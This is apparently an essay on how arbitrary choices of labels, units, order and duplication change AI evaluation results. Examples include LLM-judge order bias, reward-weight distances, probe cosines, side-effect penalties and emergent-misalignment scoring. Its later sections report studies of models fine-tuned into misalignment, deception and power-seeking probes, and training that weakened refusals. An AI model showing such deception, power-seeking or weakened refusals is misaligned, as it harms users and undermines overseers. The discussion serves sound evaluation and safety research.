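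Near-copies can still change the result. If graders prefer a near-copy of the winning model to the original 50.1% of the time, and the copy also beats every other model, an ordinary maximal lottery moves all its probability from the original to the copy. The original's developer would notice the difference, though most users wouldn't. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to pick the best clone from the best group. They prove that no rule can satisfy it while treating voters equally and returning a full ranking.

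### Changing the order or the labels

Evaluators can also change a verdict just by presenting the same options differently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. All twelve models consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their choices among sets of three portfolios were also nearly always transitive, with scores from 86% to 100%.

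The models were much less consistent about features that should not matter. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter, on average. Other labels gave similar results, so an option's position seems to matter more than its letter.

Order bias between identical portfolios is harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but it matters when two different options are close. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio P over Q adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing P, and being listed first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing either portfolio. The model chooses P 95% of the time when P comes first (log-odds of 3), but only 27% of the time when Q does (−1). Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds for P over the two orders, which gives the correct value of 1, or a 73% preference. Averaging the percentages instead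 gives 61%, which understates the preference.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this should not affect the odds between the original two. But the odds shifted in every model tested, by the equivalent of a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. If this holds for other kinds of choice, the gaps between utilities fitted to a model's answers partly reflect how the researcher laid out the question. The models answered immediately, and they might be more consistent if they could reason first.

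AI judges have the same weakness. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. The easy pairs contained answers from models of very different ability, while in the hard pairs one model wrote both answers. The table gives the share of pairs for which the second verdict was not the reverse of the first.

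| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These figures include more than the effect of order, because the models' answers were partly random and some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. An evaluator could measure this randomness by showing a model each pair twice in the same order. In the human comparisons, different people graded the two orders, so those figures also include disagreement between graders.

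Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its grading criteria once for each question, then use them for every pair, reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16%. Rewording the instructions barely changed how often one small judge was inconsistent, though its verdicts may still have differed between wordings. Changing the form of the question mattered more. On hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat's ratings of single answers agreed with its direct comparisons only 42% of the time, and no other judge did better.

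More consistent judges also made fewer errors on RewardBench 2 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

### Measures of optimisation that count outcomes

How outcomes are counted also matters when researchers try to measure how strongly an agent steers the world towards its goals. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) expresses this in bits:

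optimisation = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

An agent that reaches the single best of 8 outcomes scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so no monotone change of utility affects it. But splitting an outcome can change the score even when the agent does the same thing. Suppose the best outcome is split into 8 equally good variants, such as the same letter in 8 typefaces. Then 8 of the 15 outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, and the score falls to log₂(15/8), or about 0.9 bits. Splitting the worst outcome into 8 instead would raise the score to about 3.9 bits.

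Assigning utilities by rank has a similar problem. If the worst outcome gets 0, the next gets 1, and so on, the gap between two outcomes depends on how many others are ranked between them. This is how B′ widened B's lead under Borda counting. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* calls this method "an unjustified hack".

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score is −log₂ of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the best outcome has a default probability of 1/8, splitting it into equally good variants divides that 1/8 among them, and reaching any of them still scores 3 bits.

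The evaluator then has to choose the default. One commenter on the essay argues that this choice is essentially the whole problem, because the default makes getting a taco easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel, adds that the default must leave out the agent being measured. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. You may not know which way they will turn at each junction, but you expect to arrive. To credit the friend with steering toward the airport, you have to imagine the drive without someone trying to get there, and it isn't clear in general how to do that.

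### Using the size of the gaps

Both measures ignore how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, securing the middle one scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A measure that uses utilities could distinguish these cases, but positive affine changes to the utilities shouldn't affect it.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then measuring what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With equally likely utilities of 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best outcome scores 0.58 bits. An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score, but adding one with a utility of −1000 raises it to 1.58 bits. The essay concludes that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but by its own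 definition, the score approaches the one based on default probabilities as that outcome's utility falls.

*Optimisation Measures* asks whether any measure could do better. It sets out six requirements:

- The measure changes continuously.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't affect it.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
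- It rises with expected utility.
- The score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

The essay proves that any measure that meets all six conditions is just the gain in expected utility over the default, expressed in a standard unit such as the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. Splitting outcomes doesn't affect such a measure, but the measure adds little to expected utility, and someone still has to choose the unit.

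Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the essay describes, drops the last requirement. The score is the smallest KL divergence from the default of any distribution over outcomes with at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. If the three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, securing the middle one scores 0.33 bits. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, the score is negative, because the default has a higher expected utility than the middle outcome. The score stays the same under positive affine changes to utility, and when an outcome is split and its default probability is divided among the parts.

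None of this makes it fair to compare agents with different goals. If one copy of an agent gets an easy task and another gets an impossible one, they are equally capable, but only the first can improve on the default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the reverse problem. If one button produces the best possible world and another a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Even for a single goal, the measures in *Optimisation Measures* that follow expected utility don't track difficulty. One commenter points out that for someone who wants to maximize income, getting away with an armed robbery would score lower than taking a menial job that pays more.

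## Does the choice of features or units change the result?

Evaluators often describe an outcome by its features, such as a response's length and number of errors, and score it with a weighted sum of them. Suppose the true reward has weights (1, 1) and two learned rewards, P and Q, have weights (2, 1) and (1, 1.5). If we measure the second feature in a unit ten times larger, its values shrink to a tenth, so its weight in each reward must be ten times larger to keep that reward the same.

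| | True weights | P | Q | Distance of P | Distance of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original unit | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unit ten times larger | (1, 10) | (2, 10) | (1, 15) | 1 | 5 |

Q is closer to the truth in the first row and P is closer in the second, although each outcome's reward is unchanged under all three reward functions.

Comparing the rewards instead of the weights removes this problem. With x₁ and x₂ in their original units, P's reward for an outcome differs from the true one by x₁, and Q's by x₂/2. Rewriting the weights in another unit doesn't change these differences. To get a single distance, an evaluator can average the squared differences over a distribution of outcomes and take the square root. If both features have a root-mean-square size of 1, the distance is 1 for P and 0.5 for Q, so Q is nearer. If x₂'s is 3 and x₁'s is still 1, the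 distances are 1 and 1.5, so P is nearer. The result depends on the distribution of outcomes, just as the EPIC distance depends on its coverage distribution. But an evaluator can give reasons for including some outcomes and not others, whereas nothing about the rewards favours one unit over another.

### Recovered weights

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, often by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true weights and can easily report the distance or angle between them and the recovered weights. The angle doesn't depend on the overall scale of the reward, but it does depend on the units of the features. For example, suppose a third candidate has weights (1, 0.6). In the original unit, the cosine of the angle to the true weights is 0.981 for Q and 0.970 for the third candidate, so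 Q is closer. If the second feature's unit is ten times smaller, the cosines are 0.9988 and 0.9992, so the third candidate is closer.

Weights can also differ greatly without affecting any reward in the data. If the two features are equal in every outcome that occurs, weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) give identical rewards, and no demonstration can distinguish them. Scoring the weights would penalize a method for failing to learn something the data don't contain. If the features might take different values after deployment, the evaluator can include such outcomes in the distribution and compare the rewards there.

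The choice of units matters even when nobody knows the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar reward functions learned by different methods, because a larger group is more likely to be correct. If an evaluator grouped the functions by their weights, a change of units could change the groups.

### Regressing reward-model scores on features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each feature contributed to a reward model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset for 19 yes-or-no features. The researchers regressed the scores on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt, for a reward model trained partly on this dataset and for an earlier one trained only on other data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the coefficient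 for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The prompt constants absorb the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves on each prompt, but each reward model still has its own unit. A different unit could explain why the eloquence coefficient fell, but not why the harmlessness coefficient changed sign. The earlier model's scores ranged from −6.9 to 7.1 and the later model's from −8.5 to 6.2, so the eloquence coefficient fell from 10% of the range to 5.5%. That suggests a real decline, though each range depends only on the model's highest and lowest scores.

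Yes-or-no features have no units, but their coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. Suppose a score is 2h + 0.5f, where h is 1 for harmless texts, f is 1 for refusals, and every refusal is harmless. If the evaluator replaces "harmless" with "harmless without refusing", the formula becomes 2(h − f) + 2.5f. The coefficient for refusal rises from 0.5 to 2.5, although every text's score stays the same. The coefficient was the difference in score between a refusal and a harmless text that isn't a refusal, and it is now the difference between a refusal and a harmful text.

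Revel and colleagues also measure how training changed each pair's scores. They treat the scores of the chosen and rejected responses as the two coordinates of a vector, and calculate the angle between the vectors before and after training. This angle depends on the arbitrary constant added to every score. If the scores are (2, 1) before training and (1, 2) after it, the angle is 37 degrees. Adding 10 to every score reduces the angle to 5 degrees, and subtracting 1.5 raises it to 180, although the reward model reverses the same preference in all three cases. The same study also found that the share of pairs in which the reward model's preference matched people's rose from 57% to 74%. This result is safer because it depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

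### Directions inside a model

A language model represents text at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions in activation space that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A linear probe is a set of weights that predicts a concept from the activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

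The cosine between two activation directions depends on the coordinates. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D. The output stays the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but the angles between directions can change. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Stretching the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

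*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) made such changes to two small image classifiers. The classifiers' predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations for different images changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. Cain reports that about 28% of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. That seems too high, because the overlap of 0.72 is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With that overlap, about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same. The experiment shows how equivalent networks can differ, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary training runs differ.

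Comparing a probe with a steering vector is even riskier because, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out, the two transform in opposite ways. Multiplying a coordinate by ten multiplies that entry of the steering vector by ten, but the probe's weight must be divided by ten to give the same prediction, just as a reward's weight changes with the unit of its feature. If both vectors start as (1, 1), rescaling the second coordinate this way changes the steering vector to (1, 10) and the probe to (1, 0.1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20.

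One reply is that training produces one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that a researcher who wants to generalize must show that the angles are stable across training runs. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that cosine similarity is appropriate when the training objective was designed to make angles meaningful. This doesn't apply to the usual training of language models, which rewards only accurate prediction of the next word.

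### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show why this training doesn't determine the angles at a language model's last layer. The model represents the preceding text x by a vector λ(x) and each possible next word y by a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every probability unchanged. Conversely, for the class of models in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two models with the same output probabilities must have representations related by an invertible linear map.

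Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word can be English or French whether it refers to a man or a woman ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that learning one of these properties of a random word from the vocabulary says little about the other. This leads to

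⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. If someone stretches a coordinate, the covariance changes too and cancels the effect. For example, if the covariance is the identity matrix, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Stretching the second coordinate threefold gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), but the formula now divides the product of the second entries by 9, so the result is still 1 − 1 = 0.

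The requirement leaves one free number per dimension in the inner product, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing the values. In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs of the 27 concepts they tested were nearly perpendicular. Adding the male-to-female direction changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it appears, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to related work on categories and hierarchies of concepts. The steering result is more persuasive, but neither result covers a model's middle layers, where most probes for honesty or deception operate.

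### Probes and trait directions in alignment research

Work on lie detection shows that the choice of inner product matters in practice. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to detect several kinds of falsehood in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each on the others. They compared the probes using

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where u and v are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so it compares probes in the same way as comparing rewards over a distribution of outcomes. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), covered three models and 24 datasets. The correlation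 explained at least 93% in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%.

Ordinary cosine similarity does worse because it counts every coordinate equally, including those that barely vary. If the second coordinate is independent of the first and has a tenth of its standard deviation, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two probes detect different things. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes for each of three behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, and interprets cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". Correlating the probes' scores would test more directly whether they detect different things.

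The correlation is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, and an evaluator could use those examples to test the old probe directly. The correlation also worked less well (79%) when the reference probe was the difference between two average activations, which is how researchers often find trait directions.

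Fixed thresholds for cosine similarity are especially hard to justify. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) treats two personality traits as strongly overlapping if their directions have a cosine above 0.5. But in GPT-2, pairs of randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine of 0.997, according to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026). Whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the data vary equally in every direction, reduces this to nearly zero. Trait directions are less affected because they are differences between two averages, and subtracting removes any component common to all activations, but the meaning of 0.5 still depends on the coordinates.

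Some alignment studies now check for this problem. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how training moved four models along seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking. A single combination of the traits accounted for 79% of the variation. Overlap between the trait directions could have produced this result, but after the researchers corrected for it, the figure was still 67% to 98%, depending on the model. The correction uses ordinary angles, which depend on the coordinates, so it doesn't rule out every effect of the coordinates.

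Their detector of harmful training provides stronger evidence. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones on three datasets that the researchers had not used to build it. One version uses a random forest, which splits each trait's score at a threshold, so multiplying all of one trait's scores by ten would not change its predictions.

### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, such as a layer's activations before and after training. The evaluator subtracts the average activation from each set and takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs within each set. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of inner products. It stays the same if someone rotates or reflects the activations, adds a constant vector to them, or multiplies them all by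 the same nonzero number, but it changes if they stretch a single coordinate. For example, if four inputs have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), stretching the second coordinate tenfold lowers the CKA with the original from 1 to 0.71.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, is unaffected by any invertible linear change, which can make it useless when there are too few test inputs. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result that no measure with this property can generally distinguish two layers that have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the evaluator would need more than 4,096 inputs to learn anything from such a measure.

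Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA to study why training on harmless reasoning examples can weaken a model's refusals. In Qwen2.5-3B, this training raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 10% to 20%. Measured by CKA distance, activations at layer 23 changed 2.27 times as much for harmful requests as for harmless ones. Stretching some coordinates could change that ratio, so it helps that linear probes also indicated that these layers had encoded the decision to refuse before the training.

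Zhu and colleagues also found a negative cosine between the directions for correct reasoning and for refusal in the middle and deep layers. Its average size was only about 0.13, and a change of coordinates could easily reverse the sign of an ordinary cosine that small. They calculated the cosine after whitening the activations. Complete whitening removes the dependence on coordinates, but the result still depends on the texts used to estimate the covariance. In the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, safety got worse while reasoning performance held up. The 14B version and two models from other developers did not show this combination.

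Lengths need even more care than angles. In the 7B model, training moved the activations away from refusal by an average of 7.08 in that model's own units. Nghiem and colleagues found that the typical size of activations differed about 80-fold among their models, and they divided by each model's typical size before making comparisons.

### Entropy of continuous outcomes

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a continuous quantity with density p(x), it is the average of −log p(x), so a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length L has entropy log L. A distance spread evenly between 0 and 1 kilometre has an entropy of 0 in kilometres and log 1000, or 6.9, in metres. In general, replacing x with an increasing function y = g(x) divides the density by g′(x), so

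entropy of y = entropy of x + E[log g′(x)].

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q doesn't change, because it averages log(p/q) and both densities are divided by the same g′(x).

A change of unit adds the same constant to every entropy, so it can't change which of two distributions has more. A nonlinear change of variable, such as taking the logarithm, can reverse the order. Suppose one robot pushes objects with a force spread evenly between 1 and 2 newtons, and another with a force spread evenly between 10 and 12. The second robot's distribution has more entropy when the variable is force, but less when it is the logarithm of force.

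| | Entropy of the force | Entropy of its logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 newtons | 0 | −0.39 |
| 10 to 12 newtons | 0.69 | −1.70 |

The second robot's forces vary more in newtons, but the first robot's vary more on a logarithmic scale. A training method that rewards varied actions could therefore favour either robot, depending on which scale its designer used. Dividing the forces into bins doesn't avoid this choice, because the bins can be equally wide on either scale. Penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy avoids the choice of scale, but someone has to choose the reference policy.

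### Penalties for side effects

Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage an agent from disrupting its surroundings without requiring designers to list everything people value. One such penalty, relative reachability, compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent's action has put out of reach.

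Suppose an agent might break a vase, which nobody can repair. It can turn the intact vase or rearrange the broken pieces freely.

| How the designer describes the states | States lost by breaking the vase | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact or broken | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Intact in 9 orientations, or broken | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Intact, or broken with the pieces in 9 arrangements | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

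If breaking the vase earns a reward of 0.3 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the agent breaks it only under the third description. The designer could make the nine arrangements count together as one state, which would restore the penalty of 0.5. But deciding how much an intact vase should count relative to broken pieces requires a value judgment, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

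Attainable utility preservation instead penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Suppose the goals are to keep the vase upright, reach the door and turn on a lamp, each scored from 0 to 1. Breaking the vase makes one of the three impossible, so the penalty, which is the average change across the goals, is 0.33. If the designer describes the vase in more detail and adds goals to keep it on the table and full of water, the agent loses three goals out of five and the penalty rises to 0.6. Scoring the original vase goal from 0 to 10 would also raise the penalty, from 0.33 to 3.3. Scoring every goal on the same range solves the problem with units, but the penalty still depends on how many of the goals concern the vase.

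## How can an evaluator test a metric before relying on it?

A side-effect penalty depends on how many goals concern the vase, and a mean rating depends on the spacing of the labels. In both cases someone chose a number that the evidence didn't settle. An evaluator can look for such choices before trusting a metric:

1. State what the data establish, and so which transformations are admissible.
2. Base the verdict only on what those transformations leave unchanged.
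3. Keep every distinction that the decision needs.
4. Duplicate some cases and change some units, and check that the verdict stays the same.
5. Report the range of relabellings under which the verdict survives.

Perrier's proposal includes declaring the admissible transformations. Relying only on what those transformations preserve is measurement theorists' test of a meaningful statement. The duplication check adapts Tideman's test for voting rules, and the range of relabellings comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur's work on surveys. The requirement to keep the distinctions a decision needs follows recent work on decision-aligned metrics. The checklist that combines these ideas is not an established standard.

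Sometimes no metric can pass the whole list, because the decision depends on a distinction that the data don't contain. Pairwise choices, for example, don't show how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one dangerous dose. The evaluator then has to collect other data or make a weaker claim.

### Matching invariance to the decision

Invariance can't be the only goal, because a metric that gives every model a score of 100 is invariant under every transformation but can't help anyone choose a model. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) give a criterion that excludes such metrics. They study metrics for predicted probabilities and ask whether a better score means better decisions.

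Let M(f) be the metric's value for a set of predictions f, where lower is better. Let cost(f) be the average cost of acting on those predictions, over a family of possible decisions with chosen weights. The metric is decision-aligned if, for some choice of weights, cost(f) is a strictly increasing function of M(f). Schneider and colleagues prove that, for given weights, this is equivalent to two conditions:

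- if M(f₁) < M(f₂), then cost(f₁) < cost(f₂);
- if M(f₁) = M(f₂), then cost(f₁) = cost(f₂).

The constant score fails the condition on ties because it gives equal scores to predictions with different costs. A metric that also rewarded neat formatting would fail the condition on strict order because it would separate predictions that lead to the same decisions. Any monotone transformation of an aligned metric is also aligned.

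Suppose a filter blocks a response if the predicted probability of harm is high enough, and letting a harmful response through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The filter should then block whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Two filters, P and Q, score ten responses, two of which are harmful.

| | Harmful responses | Eight harmless responses | Accuracy with a 50% cut-off | Harmful responses missed with a 10% cut-off |
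| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05 each | 80% | 0 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.05 | 0.05 each | 90% | 1 |

Q is more accurate, but P leads to better decisions. Accuracy is aligned with this family of decisions only if all the weight is on the case where both kinds of error cost the same. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, weights all cost ratios evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected calibration error isn't aligned under any weights, because whether changing one prediction improves it can depend on the other predictions, while the cost of each blocking decision doesn't depend on them.

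Schneider and colleagues call even the Brier score's equal weights pathological and recommend weights that reflect how bad each kind of error plausibly is. The criticism seems harsh if nobody knows how bad the errors are, but in safety work an evaluator usually knows at least that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The choice of weights hardly matters here, because P is better whenever a miss is between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

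The criterion covers all possible predictions, so a metric can fail it and still rank the available models correctly. It also assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't detect errors in them.

### Common metrics compared

In the table, "yes" means that the change never alters the choice between two candidates, and "no" means that it can. A change of unit here means multiplying only some of the numbers, such as one grader's ratings, the scores on one prompt or the values of one feature, by a positive constant.

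| Metric | Shift all scores | Scale all scores | Monotone relabelling | Clone a prompt | Change of unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rating | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Median rating | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share below a cut-off, cut-off kept at the same number | no | no | no | no | no |
| Share below a cut-off, cut-off relabelled with the ratings | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
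| Accuracy within prompts | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Win rate | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean reward on the same prompts | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Distance between reward weights | yes | yes | not defined | no, if someone clones a feature | no |

With an even number of ratings, the median can be the average of two labels, so relabelling can affect it. Monotone relabelling isn't defined for weights because the relabelled reward may no longer be a weighted sum.

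Every metric fails the clone test because each one counts cases. The evaluator therefore has to justify the mix of prompts, whichever metric they use. Giving each group of near-duplicates the weight of one prompt helps, if the evaluator can identify the near-duplicates.

Repeated answers to one prompt also affect the margin of error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test with 5,200 judged answers to 8 distinct prompts. Treating those answers as independent would not change the average, but it could understate the standard error by a factor of up to about 25.

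### Remedies and their costs

Canonicalisation works if the evaluator knows exactly which changes are harmless, as with potential shaping. It removes arbitrary differences but adds no information, and the result can depend on the coverage distribution and on noise in the estimates.

Ranks and quantiles remove every monotone change, but they also discard the sizes of the gaps, and adding clones can change them.

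Anchoring ties the scale to fixed reference points. Two anchors set the zero and the unit, but not how responses are spaced between them. If the worst and best responses stay at 0 and 100, a response at 50 can still move to 10 or 90 without changing the order. Adding more anchors limits this movement, provided that all judges interpret them the same way.

Only new cardinal data, such as choices between gambles or the amounts graders say they would pay, can show how large the gaps are. Collecting the data takes graders' time, and their answers may also reflect dislike of risk or a tendency to overstate.

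Reporting bounds requires no new data, so it makes sense to compute them first, though they may be too wide to settle the question. If the verdict is the same under every plausible relabelling, the evaluator doesn't need the other remedies. Otherwise, the bounds show which gaps are worth measuring.

### An audit of emergent misalignment scores

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies kept the original scoring method. In this method, a judge model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and separately rates its coherence. Researchers discard answers with a coherence of 50 or less, and usually refusals and stray code too. The misalignment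 rate is the share of the remaining answers with an alignment rating below 30.

The usual instructions describe 0 as totally misaligned and 100 as totally aligned but don't explain what a 30 means, so at best the ratings establish an order between those two ends. A comparison of two models with 100 answers each shows how the choice of summary matters.

| | Rated 20 | Rated 30 | Rated 90 | Mean | Below 30 | 30 or below |
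| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 10 | 0 | 90 | 83 | 10% | 10% |
| N | 5 | 15 | 80 | 77.5 | 5% | 20% |

M has the higher mean. But relabelling the 30s as 80s, which keeps the order, raises N's mean to 85 and puts N ahead. The share below 30 doesn't change, because the same answers fall below the cut-off. Good answers also can't offset bad ones in the share, as they can in the mean. A model with 16 answers at 20 and 84 at 95 would have the same mean as M, 83, but a misalignment rate of 16%.

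However, the share doesn't distinguish a 0 from a 29, or a 30 from a 100, so moving the cut-off can change whether M or N looks better. N looks better if only ratings below 30 count as misaligned, but M looks better if a 30 also counts.

This happens with real ratings. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data. The misalignment rate was 26.87% if a rating of exactly 30 didn't count as misaligned and 42.00% if it did. They recommend averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, which gave 32.71% under either rule.

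Averaging solves the problem of ties at the cut-off but, as with Girrbach and colleagues' averaged ratings, makes the result depend on the spacing of the labels. An evaluator could instead add up the judge's probabilities for ratings below the cut-off. Relabelling doesn't change that total, though the evaluator still has to decide how to treat a rating of 30.

The choice of judge also matters. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and scored its answers in several ways.

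| Judge and method | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, ratings below 30 | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average below 30 | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, ratings below 30 | 8.02% |
| GPT-4o mini, ratings of 30 or below | 9.62% |

Nghiem and colleagues label a training checkpoint dangerous if its rate exceeds 6%. They chose that threshold for their own models and judge, and applying it here would make the same answers safe by two methods and dangerous by the other two. The rates also need a baseline, because the 4.01% that Gupta and colleagues cite after training on deliberately misaligned code is lower than the 5.88% after training on harmless preferences.

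Using the same cut-off doesn't make studies comparable if the scale changes. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the usual cut-offs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence, but its judge prompt is worded differently and defines 100 as "helpful, safe, ethical". Changing the coherence cut-off can also affect the measured rate of misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises it from 50 to 99 in some experiments to keep only clearly coherent answers. If 20 of 100 answers are misaligned and the stricter cut-off removes 10 of those and no others, the rate falls from 20% to 11%.

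Comparisons between models can be much more stable than rates when the cut-off changes. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and ranked the models under 15 combinations of cut-offs. The rank correlation with the default order averaged 0.984. Only models with similar scores swapped places, and the top two and bottom two never moved. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its cut-off from 50 to 90 and found that the rates changed but the overall difference before and after fine-tuning persisted.

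The size of a difference between two groups' scores is less reliable than its direction. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two judges rated the same 100 answers from 0 to 10. They agreed on which of two groups had the higher average, but one put the difference at 1.04 points and the other at 0.54.

Even with fixed cut-offs and judges, which model changed more can depend on how researchers express the change. Domingues and colleagues divide each increase in misaligned behaviour by the largest increase possible. On average, fine-tuning raised the rate of deception by 35 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B and by 27 in Ministral-3-14B. But Ministral started from a higher rate, so its increase was 64% of the possible maximum, compared with 59% for Gemma. Researchers can't tell from the models' answers which comparison is right.

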